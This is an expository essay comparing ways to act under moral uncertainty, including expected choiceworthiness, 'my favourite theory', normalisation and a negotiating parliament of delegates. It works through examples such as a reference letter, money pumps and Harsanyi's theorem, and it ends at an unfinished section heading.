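# Negotiation among moral theories compared with a single utility function

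## Acting when moral theories disagree

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is right, rather than about the facts. A person can know all the relevant consequences of an act and still not know whether she ought to do it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that will protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what each option will do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and she can't find out by learning more about nets or restaurants.

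From the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, Catholic theologians argued about a version of this problem when they asked what a believer should do if the Church Fathers disagreed on a moral matter. Modern philosophers had written little about it by 2020, when MacAskill and colleagues counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length. In the most popular approach since then, a person who is uncertain which moral theory is right combines the rival theories into one set of numbers and picks the option with the highest. Another approach treats her as a group of imagined delegates, or sub-agents, one for each theory she takes seriously, who negotiate over what she will do. The question here is whether such a negotiation can replace the single set of numbers, and the answer depends a good deal on what the numbers are.

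### Credences, choiceworthiness and utility functions

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, in this case the claim that a moral theory is true. It measures her confidence rather than an objective chance, because no random process decides whether utilitarianism is true.

MacAskill and colleagues argue against giving one's own moral theory a credence close to 1, because ethics is hard, equally intelligent and well-read people disagree about it, and people are overconfident about nearly everything. In the psychological research they cite, people who say they are 98 per cent certain are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody can check moral beliefs against known answers, so this figure applies to ethics only by analogy, but it is still a reason to distrust a credence of 0.98 in any contested claim.

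An option's choiceworthiness according to a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Some theories may only rank options, while others also imply how much better one option is than another. Philosophers use a tool from decision theory to express these differences as numbers.

A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number, where "expected" means the average weighted by probability. An option with a 70 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected number of 7. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when an agent's preferences have a utility function behind them. They looked at preferences over gambles, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and laid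 down four conditions, now known as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. In the version that Demski sets out in an online reference entry on the theorem, they come to this:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. No pair is left unranked.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
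- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some gamble between A and C, at the right odds, that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

By the theorem, an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function (EconPort, a university teaching site for economics, has a short statement of the theorem). The converse also holds, so an agent meets the conditions exactly when it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a single function. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected values, because the theorem is only about patterns of preference.

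Continuity also gives a way to assign the numbers. The best outcome gets 10 and the worst gets 0. Any outcome in between gets its number from the odds of the gamble between best and worst that the agent finds equally good. If she is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, then B gets 7. She could have used 100 and 50 instead of 10 and 0 to represent the same preferences. In general, one can multiply a utility function by any positive number and add any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing the preferences it represents, so the zero and the size of the unit are both arbitrary. The ratio of one difference to another stays the same. On every such scale, the difference between B and the worst outcome is more than twice the difference between the best outcome and B.

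Suppose that two moral theories each come with a choiceworthiness scale of this kind. The numbers on each scale have meaning only within that theory. A 10 on one scale need not be as weighty as a 10 on the other, just as ten dollars need not be worth ten yen, and neither theory supplies an exchange rate. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) assume that no theory has a privileged zero and that there is no privileged way to compare units between theories. An intertheoretic comparison is a comparison between the size of a difference in one theory and the size of a difference in another. Whether anyone can make such comparisons without being arbitrary is among the most disputed questions in the subject.

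A person who is unsure which moral theory is right can sometimes choose between options without knowing how the theories' units compare. If one option is at least as choiceworthy as another on every theory she gives any credence to, and more choiceworthy on at least one, then switching to it is a Pareto improvement, with the theories as the parties. Much of the case for negotiation rests on finding such improvements.

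### Two ways to stand in for a utility function

The claim that negotiation can replace a utility function may mean that a single function could describe the negotiating person's choices. Whether an observer who sees only those choices, across many situations and gambles, could fit one function to all of them depends on whether the choices satisfy the axioms, which can be settled by proof.

Or the claim may be about guidance. In that case, the question is whether someone who has to make a decision would get as good an answer by working out what her delegates would agree on as by using a utility function. Economists use expected utility theory to predict choices, whereas Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, treat it as a norm that essentially tells a person facing uncertainty to prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability.

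Either claim can be true without the other. A man who consistently maximises his neighbours' misery satisfies all four axioms, but nobody should take moral guidance from his utility function. Conversely, a procedure might give advice that looks wise each time, yet choose B over A, C over B and A over C. No utility function fits those choices, though philosophers disagree about whether that is a serious objection to the advice.

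### A reference for a weak colleague

A small example helps to compare the rules. A manager must write a reference for a colleague whose work is weak and who badly needs the next job. She has a credence of 0.60 in a utilitarian theory, on which the best act produces the most welfare overall. She has 0.25 in a deontological theory, on which duties such as the duty not to deceive come first, and 0.15 in a virtue-based theory, on which the right act is what an honest and kind person would do. She can write a false, glowing letter, write a blunt letter that includes every weakness, or talk to the colleague first and then write a truthful letter that stresses his strengths.

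| Option | Utilitarian (0.60) | Deontological (0.25) | Virtue-based (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False glowing letter | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluntly complete letter | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Talk, then a truthful letter that stresses strengths | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The numbers are stipulations, picked so that the theories disagree. A real utilitarian might well score the false letter low, once she counted the cost to the next employer and to everyone who relies on references. Each column runs from 0 to 10 on that theory's own scale, and the common range is a convenience that says nothing about how the columns compare. (It is also a stipulation that duties and virtues yield numbers of this sort in the first place, which some philosophers doubt.)

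Within a column, though, the numbers have a definite meaning. The deontological 7 for the talk means that, on that theory, the talk is exactly as good as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the blunt letter and a 30 per cent chance of the false one. The utilitarian 4 means the talk is as good as a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the false letter and a 60 per cent chance of the blunt one.

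None of the three options is a Pareto improvement on another, since each scores highest on a different theory. But suppose the manager can't decide and chooses at random, writing the false letter with probability 0.35 and the blunt letter with probability 0.65. That lottery scores 3.5, 6.5 and 2.6 on the three theories. The talk scores 4, 7 and 10, which is better on every theory she takes seriously, and she can see this without knowing how to convert one theory's scores into another's.

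### Whether the credences should matter at all

According to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden hold that ignorance of morality doesn't change what a person should do, even if ignorance of the facts does. On this view, the manager should do what the true moral theory requires, whatever her credence in it. Weatherson argues that a good person cares about the colleague's need and the employer's trust, and that caring about "doing right" as such is a kind of fetishism. He also warns of a regress, since anyone unsure about morality can be unsure how to handle that uncertainty. Harman argues that a false belief that a wrong act is required doesn't excuse the person who holds it, because that person already cares too little about the features that make the act wrong.

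MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. If it counts for nothing, giving everything to the human scores 50, splitting the drug 49, and giving everything to the chimpanzee 0. If it counts fully, the same options score 50, 98 and 100. Susan is certain that splitting the drug is slightly wrong, because it is not the best option on either view. Yet doing anything else seems reckless, so there must be some sense of "should" that depends on her moral credences. On fetishism, they answer that a decent person can care both about the colleague and about acting rightly. They also note that Weatherson himself allows someone to hold back from an act because it might be cowardly or might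 be free riding, and that most moral uncertainty can be redescribed in such terms. They add that anyone with a theory of rational choice faces the threat of a regress.

I would not call the dispute closed, but a distinction takes much of the heat out of it. -

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) distinguish three senses of "should". The objective sense assumes full knowledge, the subjective sense allows for ignorance of the facts, and the "super-subjective" sense allows for ignorance of both the facts and morality. Harman and Weatherson may be right about the objective "should", and Harman may also be right about blame. The manager would like to act on the objective answer, but she can't because she doesn't know what it is, and her letter is due.

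### My favourite theory

The simplest way to let credences guide action is to follow the theory with the highest credence, a rule philosophers call "my favourite theory". Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it matches what many people do when they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. The rule is easy to apply and needs no intertheoretic comparisons. Under it, the manager writes the false letter because utilitarianism has the highest credence, 0.60.

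Suppose she learns that utilitarianism comes in three versions, which measure welfare by pleasure, by satisfied preferences and by a list of goods. She finds them equally plausible, and all three favour the false letter. Her 0.60 credence in utilitarianism splits into three credences of 0.20, so deontology becomes her favourite at 0.25 and she must write the blunt letter, although neither the facts about the colleague nor her overall confidence in utilitarianism has changed. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a more extreme example of the same fault. Someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism must act as an egoist, even where she is 90 per cent sure that the egoist's act is wrong.

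A defender of the rule needs a principled way to count theories. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed in 2014 that two theories count as versions of the same theory only if you are certain never to face a situation in which they call for different acts. MacAskill and colleagues think this makes the problem worse, because almost any two versions differ somewhere and so count as separate theories. They imagine a woman who is nearly certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more, but unsure how much more. She has 1 per cent credence in each of 98 versions of it and 2 per cent in utilitarianism. Under the 2014 principle, utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so she follows it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism agree that she should do something else.

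Gustafsson replies that the critics may think the 98 versions naturally belong together, in which case there is a natural way to group theories and "my favourite theory" can use it. Or they may be assuming a different rule, "my favourite option", on which a person does whatever is most likely to be permissible. Under that rule, the false letter keeps its 0.60 however finely utilitarianism is divided, but the rule can lead to cyclic choices, as majority voting can. The first half of this reply is fair but incomplete, because until somebody supplies the natural grouping, the manager cannot tell whether to lie for her colleague or list his faults.

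The rule's other fault is that it ignores stakes. Gustafsson illustrates this with two theories, one slightly more credible than the other, say 0.55 against 0.45. One option is worth 5 on the more credible theory and 1 on the less credible one, while the alternative is worth 4 on both. My favourite theory selects the first option, which risks losing three units to gain one, at odds only slightly better than even. The problem is worse for Susan, because no theory ranks splitting the drug first, so no rule that always follows some theory's first choice will ever let her split it. In the manager's case, the rule ignores the fact that the talk is the second-best option on theories that together have 0.85 of her credence, and the best on the theory that has the rest.

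However, the claim that three units on one theory outweigh one unit on another requires an intertheoretic comparison, and Gustafsson long regarded this point as a sufficient defence against the complaint about stakes. Total and average utilitarianism show why such comparisons are difficult. In a population of a million, an act that raises total welfare by one unit raises average welfare by a millionth of a unit. If a unit of average welfare counts the same as a unit of total welfare, average utilitarianism will hardly ever affect a decision, and any other exchange rate looks made up. The complaint about stakes requires such a rate.

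He changed his mind because of an argument that does not compare units across theories. A person gives credence 0.5 to each of two theories and knows that she is about to read a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory she then finds more probable and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. My favourite theory selects the bold option in either case. But if the first theory is true, the probability that the argument will favour it is 0.6, so before she reads the argument, the bold plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, compared with 4 for the safe plan. The same holds for the second theory by symmetry. More generally, if the argument shifts her credence by ε, the bold plan is worth 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is less than 4 whenever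 ε is below 0.25.

So the rule commits her to a plan that is worse, in expectation, on every theory she believes might be true. If delegates for the two theories had met before the news came, both would have asked for the safe plan. Gustafsson grants that it looks strange for the choice she faces to depend on which theory the argument happens to favour, and he builds a more complicated case without this feature. He now rejects My Favourite Theory, and he finds the same flaw in My Favourite Option and several other rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, which averages the theories' scores by credence, selects the safe option in both situations, provided that someone can first put the scores on a common scale.

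## The case for a single utility function

Suppose for a moment that somebody has put the scores on a common scale. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC for short) then selects the option with the highest credence-weighted average. If the manager reads the columns of her table as one scale from 0 to 10, she gets:

- False glowing letter: 0.60 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 = 6.0
- Bluntly complete letter: 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.1
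- Talk, then a truthful letter: 0.60 × 4 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.15 × 10 = 5.65

So she should write the false letter. My favourite theory gave the same answer, but it would have done so however well the talk scored on the other two theories, whereas under MEC the two options score close together. The talk would score higher if her credence in utilitarianism dropped to 0.57 and the other two theories shared the remainder in their old proportions. It would also score higher at her present credences if one utilitarian unit were worth less than about 0.9 of a unit on the other scales. A defender of MEC therefore needs to tell her where the exchange rate comes from, though she might first ask why she should average at all.

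### Why moral doubt might be like any other doubt

MacAskill and colleagues start from expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty about facts. People are uncertain about biology, history and arithmetic, and nobody proposes a separate theory of rational choice for each, so it would be odd if morality alone needed its own.

Expected value applies to uncertainty about necessary truths too, so it can apply to moral truths even if they, if there are any, are necessary. The thousandth decimal digit of π, for example, is not a matter of chance. Someone who hasn't worked it out should still have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is, even though an ideal reasoner would already know the digit.

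The other example is more persuasive. Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might urgently need to find out which she has before she orders dinner, and might reasonably spend a good deal of money on finding out, which seems absurd.

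Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the casino analogy overlooks a difference, which is that every outcome at a casino table has a value in dollars. Without some such shared measure, nobody could compute an expected value. They also find it less attractive to look for the best gamble among moral theories than to look for the best compromise. The first reply limits the chicken example more than it refutes it. Sophie's two hypotheses share a measure because they agree about how bad it is to eat a person and differ only over whether a chicken is one, whereas utilitarianism and a theory of absolute duties have no shared measure. The argument from analogy is therefore strong for theories that differ in a detail, and it weakens as the differences grow.

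The case for a single utility function also has whatever weaknesses expected utility theory has. MacAskill and colleagues claim that the same theory should apply to moral and factual uncertainty, and they are open to one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes if it is right for both. To justify a plain average, one also needs a reason to think that rational preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

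### Paying for what you already have

The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that a person whose preferences break them can end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew from the start which offers were coming. Philosophers call this a money-pump argument. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank is worth $500 to her. But she won't give up $1,000 for rank, so she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, and her preferences form a cycle. The dean charges her $20 for each swap. She swaps the full professorship for the assistant post, the assistant post for the associate post, and the associate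 post for the full professorship, so she has paid $60 to get back her original offer.

As it stands, the story proves little, because someone who knew the dean's plan could escape. She would foresee that taking the associate post leads on to the full professorship minus fees, which she likes less than the assistant post, and she would stop at the assistant post. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers, and this version works on a person with perfect foresight:

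1. The dean offers to confirm the full professorship for $20 and leave her in peace.
2. If she refuses, he offers to replace it with the associate post, and if she accepts, the matter is closed.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to replace it with the assistant post. Whatever she answers, he makes no further offer.

She reasons backwards from the last step. At the third step she would accept, since she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. Her choice at the second step is therefore between the associate post and the assistant post, and she would take the associate post. Her choice at the first step is then between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. She prefers the full professorship even after losing $20, so she pays. Yet she held the full professorship at the start and could have kept it for free by refusing three times.

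Each of her choices was sensible given her preferences, so the fault seems to lie in the preferences. The argument assumes that, at each step, only the outcomes still open to her should matter. A resolute person who stuck to the plan "refuse three times" would keep her $20, but at the last step she would have to turn down the assistant post when she would rather have it. Gustafsson argues that resoluteness does not really solve the problem. The pump also applies only to circles of strict preference. Extending it to every breach of transitivity requires further premises, including completeness, which some philosophers reject.

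People who violate independence can fall into a similar trap. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but would also rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million than a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both sides, so independence forbids the switch. Suppose a woman with these preferences holds the one-in-three chance of $3 million in two stages. With probability two thirds she gets to toss a coin for the money, and otherwise she gets nothing. She learns that if she reaches the coin toss, she will be offered a sure $1 million instead, and she knows she would accept. So if she does nothing now, she effectively holds a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her original lottery. She will therefore pay a small fee today to have the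 later offer withdrawn, even though she could keep the original lottery for free by declining the offer when it comes.

Gustafsson finds only an argument that is almost a money pump for continuity, but the axioms that rules for moral uncertainty most often violate are transitivity and independence. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories. The first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. If she compares the options in pairs and sides with the majority, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two theories to one. The dean could run his scheme on her, and the fee could be anything that all three theories count as a loss, such as one fewer bed net given to a child.

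With a fixed common scale, MEC avoids both traps. It gives every option one number, so its preferences can't form a cycle. The number for a lottery is the average of the numbers for its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, so mixing the same third option into two others in equal proportion never reverses the preference between them.

### From the axioms to a weighted sum

The money pumps, if they work, show that the person as a whole should have a utility function, but not that it should be related to the utility functions of the theories she believes in. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 establishes most of that connection. Harsanyi was thinking of a society and its citizens, but the mathematics is the same if the citizens are moral theories and the society is one person.

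The theorem has three premises. Every theory ranks lotteries in line with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so has a utility function; call these u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. The person's own preferences over the same lotteries also satisfy the axioms, which gives her a utility function V. And whenever every theory is indifferent between two lotteries, so is she, a condition known as Pareto indifference. It follows that there are fixed numbers w₁ to wₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery L,

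V(L) = w₁u₁(L) + w₂u₂(L) + … + wₙuₙ(L) + c.

The proof starts by listing the scores that the theories give each lottery, such as (4, 7, 10) for the manager's talk. If two lotteries have the same list, every theory is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference V is the same for both. V therefore depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, the list for the coin toss is halfway between their lists, because each theory's utility function is an expectation. V is also an expectation, so its value for the coin toss is halfway between its values for the two lotteries. The same holds for other odds, with the averages weighted by the probabilities. A function of lists that preserves all these averages must be a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant, just as a function of one number that preserves them must be a straight line.

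These premises rule out giving an option a bonus for treating the theories evenly, beyond what it earns on each. Suppose there are two theories and an option scores (5, 5). A coin toss between an option that scores (10, 0) and one that scores (0, 10) also has the list (5, 5), so V must be the same for the first option and the coin toss, and it must lie halfway between V(10, 0) and V(0, 10). A rule that gives this bonus has to drop a premise, and the Nash bargaining solution drops independence.

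Harsanyi's setting requires everyone to agree on the probabilities in the lotteries. That requirement is hard for a society to meet but easy to meet here, because the delegates represent moral theories within one person's mind and can share her beliefs about the facts. The premise that each theory satisfies the axioms is more doubtful, particularly for theories of duty and virtue. If the manager also prefers every Pareto improvement, the weights can all be positive.

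The theorem does not determine the weights. With weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, she writes the false letter. If each theory instead has a weight of one third, the false letter scores 3.33, the blunt letter 4.67 and the talk 7.0, so she talks to her colleague. Both sets of weights satisfy every premise. The premises also do not require a theory's weight to rise when her credence in it rises, because they concern her preferences at a single time.

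It doesn't yet make sense to ask whether the weights equal her credences, because the weights depend on the scale used for each theory. If she rewrote the utilitarian column on a scale from 0 to 100, she would have to divide its weight by ten to keep the same preferences, although her credence hadn't changed. MEC therefore adds to the theorem the claims that there is a correct common unit for the theories and that, in this unit, each theory's weight is its credence. MacAskill and colleagues mention axiomatic arguments for averaging by Martin Peterson and Stefan Riedener. But they recommend Peterson's partly because, by that stage, they are already assuming that choiceworthiness is comparable between theories, so they need another source for the common unit.

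### Looking for a common unit

The boldest proposal is that moral theories already share a unit. Two theories may be rival estimates of a single quantity, like two people's guesses at a parcel's weight in kilograms. MacAskill and colleagues defend a "universal scale" of this kind and think comparisons between theories often make sense.

Gracely, who proposed the "my favourite theory" approach, held that a moral system is a way of seeing reality and that two such systems can't be measured against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote him and give an example. An absolutist theory of duty sorts acts into the permitted and the forbidden, while scalar utilitarianism ranks outcomes only as better or worse. It is hard to believe that both theories measure the same quantity.

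Even similar theories can fail to share a unit, as MacAskill and colleagues themselves show. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but setting the value of saving the second person equal on both theories doesn't give a single exchange rate between their units. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16 and a drug would give each of them nine more years. For the utilitarian, saving Betty as well as Annie adds 25 − 16 = 9 units. For a prioritarian who values a life by the square root of its length, it adds √25 − √16 = 1 unit, so one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian ones. If the women are 64 instead, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is worth between 16 and 17 utilitarian ones.

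In practice people do make rough comparisons without settling the metaphysics. In reply to the complaint that MEC demands too much, the same authors consider someone who has some credence in Peter Singer's view that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. When they wrote, it cost about $3,200 to save a child's life through an effective charity. On the common-sense view, a well-off person must spend $3,200 to save a child drowning in front of her, and probably even to give the child an extra one-in-ten chance of survival. So if Singer is right, giving matters at least ten times as much as what she loses by it if he is wrong, and a credence of 10 per cent in his view is enough to make giving the better choice. If the extra chance were only one in a hundred, the intuition would be less secure, so below a credence of about 1 per cent she may be free to keep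 the money. The argument is very rough, as the authors acknowledge, but it derives a usable range of credences from an ordinary judgement. It works because the person can imagine both verdicts from within one moral outlook, which someone torn between Kant and Bentham cannot do.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Even if the theories are incomparable, one can adopt a common unit as a matter of policy. Ted Lockhart proposed that in every decision the best available option should count as equally good on all theories, and the worst as equally bad. This is normalising by range, which the manager did without saying so when she let all her columns run from 0 to 10.

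An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows how much such a choice matters. A person gives credence 0.5 to each of two theories. Options A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on the first theory, and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. If she uses these scores as given, C beats B by 50 to 49.5. If she rescales the second theory's scores to run from 0 to 10, B wins with 9, against 5 for each of the others. If she awards points by rank alone, as the Borda rule from voting theory does, all three options tie. MacAskill and colleagues reject this last method because it discards information about how much better one option is than another on each theory.

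Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance from the best option to the average one. Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about the same device in economics. Lockhart defended his principle as a kind of fair election. Sepielli answers that one can be unfair only to people, not to theories. MacAskill and colleagues agree when theories can really be compared, but they think fairness, or "equal say", is a sensible aim when they can't, because an arbitrary exchange rate would favour one theory. For instance, equating total and average utilitarianism at a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people would let the average view win almost every time, while counting their units as equal lets the total view win.

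They also argue that Lockhart's principle doesn't give theories an equal say, and that normalising by variance does. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, serves as the unit. The range depends only on the best and worst options. If one theory scores four options at 10, 10, 0 and 0 and another scores them at 10, 5, 5 and 0, their ranges are equal, but more is at stake under the first in a typical choice between two of the options. The standard deviations are 5 and about 3.5, so dividing by them raises the value of the second theory's unit by about 40 per cent relative to the first. The change makes no difference for the manager. In units of standard deviation, the false letter scores 1.46, the talk 1.37 and the blunt letter 0.74.

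### An application that nobody would fund

Any normalisation over the available options has an awkward consequence, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate with the case of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme. He is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has applications to fund cash transfers to poor communities, vegan leaflets, and an attempt to wipe out a disease that harms mostly people but also some animals. A fourth applicant wants to study migraine by injecting rats with a series of randomly chosen chemicals.

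| Application | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Rat injections | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah considers the two theories equally likely and normalises by range. Without the fourth application, the rat study, both columns have a range of 10, and disease eradication wins with an average of 12, against 10 for each of its rivals. Adding the rat study stretches the first column's range to 70, so he must divide that column by seven to bring its range back to 10. Cash transfers then win with an average of 5.71, against 5.57 for disease eradication. The rat study therefore changes which application gets the grant, even though neither theory ranks it above any other application.

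The manager has the same problem. She could also let the deadline pass and send nothing. If this scores −10 on the utilitarian theory, because the colleague loses the job and the employer loses an applicant, and 0 on the other two, the utilitarian range doubles and each utilitarian point counts half as much. The totals for the first three options become 3.0 for the false letter, 3.1 for the blunt letter and 4.45 for the talk. She now talks to her colleague because she noticed an option she was never going to take, and a utilitarian score of −1.1 for that option would have been enough to change her choice.

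Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options on which no other option is a Pareto improvement. This excludes the rat study and the missed deadline before normalisation, and the old verdicts return. With this repair, they think MEC does about as well on this point as bargaining, which needs a similar precaution. But an option that scored −10 on the utilitarian theory and slightly above 10 on the deontological one would not be excluded. It would come last in the totals and still change the manager's choice from the false letter to the talk. One could instead normalise once, over all possible options rather than those at hand. The verdict would then no longer change with the options at hand, but every decision would depend on what counts as a possible option, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that hopeless options would still have an influence.

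Normalising afresh for each decision also weakens the case for a single function. When there are only two options and two theories disagree about them, normalising by range or by variance makes each theory's gap the same size, so the theory with the higher credence wins. The person in Gustafsson's example about the bold and safe options would then pick the bold option whichever theory the new argument favours, because the sizes of her scores no longer count. She would end up with the plan that is worse on both theories. Gustafsson extends his argument against My Favourite Theory to variance normalisation. With three theories and pairwise choices, the rule becomes majority voting weighted by credence, so the circle of A, B and C returns.

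MacAskill and colleagues accept that their account can be intransitive across choice situations. They say that whether this leads to a bad sequence of choices depends on whether a person should foresee her later choices and pick the best sequence as a whole, which they regard as a separate question. This reply is fair, but it weakens the money-pump argument for MEC. If planning ahead protects a person from money pumps when her scale changes with the available options, it should also protect a person whose delegates vote or bargain, and then money pumps give no reason to prefer MEC to its rivals. They support MEC only when the common scale stays fixed, that is, when some kind of intertheoretic comparison is possible.

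### When a theory's weight depends on the act

Szabo and Modgil (2025) instead challenge the premise that the person should follow her theories where they all agree. In *Accounting for Context*, they let the credence in a theory vary with the act being evaluated, and they prove that MEC can then select one option over another that every theory ranks higher.

In one example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either the insulin in the left room, on which many diabetics may depend, or an unconscious patient in the right room. Under act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0. Under a two-level utilitarianism, consequences are calculated only when no good general rule applies. A rule in favour of saving lives gives the right room a score of 3. No rule covers the insulin,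 so consequences are calculated for the left room, which scores 4. Both theories favour the left room.

The robot's initial credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in the other theory. Because its computer is weak and its forecasts are unreliable, Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its score depends on a forecast, then rescale the credences to add up to 1. For the left room, both scores depend on forecasts, so rescaling returns the credences to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, only the act-utilitarian score does, so the credences become about 0.13 and 0.87. The left room's expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room's is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3, or about 2.61, so the robot chooses the right room.

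Szabo and Modgil identify this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. They illustrate it with graduate admissions at Berkeley, which can be simplified with invented figures. Suppose an easy department admits 90 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men, and a hard one admits 30 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. If 20 women apply to the easy department and 80 to the hard one, and the men do the reverse, the university admits 42 of 100 women and 68 of 100 men. Women do better in each department but worse overall because most of them applied to the hard one. In the hospital case, the theories correspond to the departments and the rooms to the two sexes. The two-level theory gives high scores to both rooms, and the right room has far more of its weight on that theory.

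The paper treats the reversal as a sign that aggregation should take account of context, not as a fault. It doesn't claim that people do adjust their credences in this way or that they ought to. It isn't clear that anyone should. An unreliable forecast is a reason to be less sure of the facts, and a utilitarian with poor information can already allow for that by averaging over the outcomes she can't tell apart. This changes the score of an act but not her credence in utilitarianism. If we use the same credences for both rooms, whatever they are, the left room wins by exactly 1, because it is ahead by 1 on each theory.

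The reversal also depends on where each theory's zero is set, which is arbitrary on a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores gives the left room 1 and the right room 0 without changing the theory's preferences. But with the same adjusted credences as before, the weighted scores are now 1.0 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. Letting weights vary from act to act would therefore require knowing how the theories' zeros compare as well as their units, and the units are already hard to find.

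## The case for a parliament that negotiates and votes

A parliament of delegates needs neither a common unit nor a common zero, because a theory's influence depends only on its number of seats. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, developed it with Toby Ord and published an informal sketch in 2009. Newberry and Ord described it more fully in 2021. A person with a credence of 0.25 in a theory imagines a parliament of 100 delegates, 25 of whom represent that theory. Before a vote, the delegates can trade support, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and the person does whatever the parliament decides.

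Such a parliament reaches the same result whether 60 utilitarians sit as one party or as three parties of 20, provided that they all favour the same option. The proposal therefore avoids the problem of how to count theories, which was a serious objection to "my favourite theory".

### A lottery that nobody draws

The voting rule affects whether delegates need to negotiate. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a theory's 51 delegates can win every vote without negotiating with the other 49. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so an option with 20 of 100 votes has a 20% chance of winning.

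Suppose 55 delegates represent one theory and favour option A, while 45 represent another and favour B. Each party scores its favourite at 10, the other's at 0, and a third option, C, at 8. Under plurality voting, the larger party gets A. Under proportional chances voting, if the parties fail to agree, the larger can expect only 5.5 and the smaller 4.5. Both do better with C, so all hundred delegates vote for it. Even a party of five can bargain, since its votes carry a 5 per cent chance of an outcome that the rest may hate.

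If a lottery really settled the matter whenever the delegates failed to agree, someone with a 5 per cent credence in egoism would act as an egoist on about one such occasion in twenty, even if the other 95 delegates found the act monstrous. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, while the person simply does whatever gets the most votes. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so the person can stipulate that they don't. She can also rule out misreported preferences, which are a persistent problem in real elections.

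### Kira's dinner

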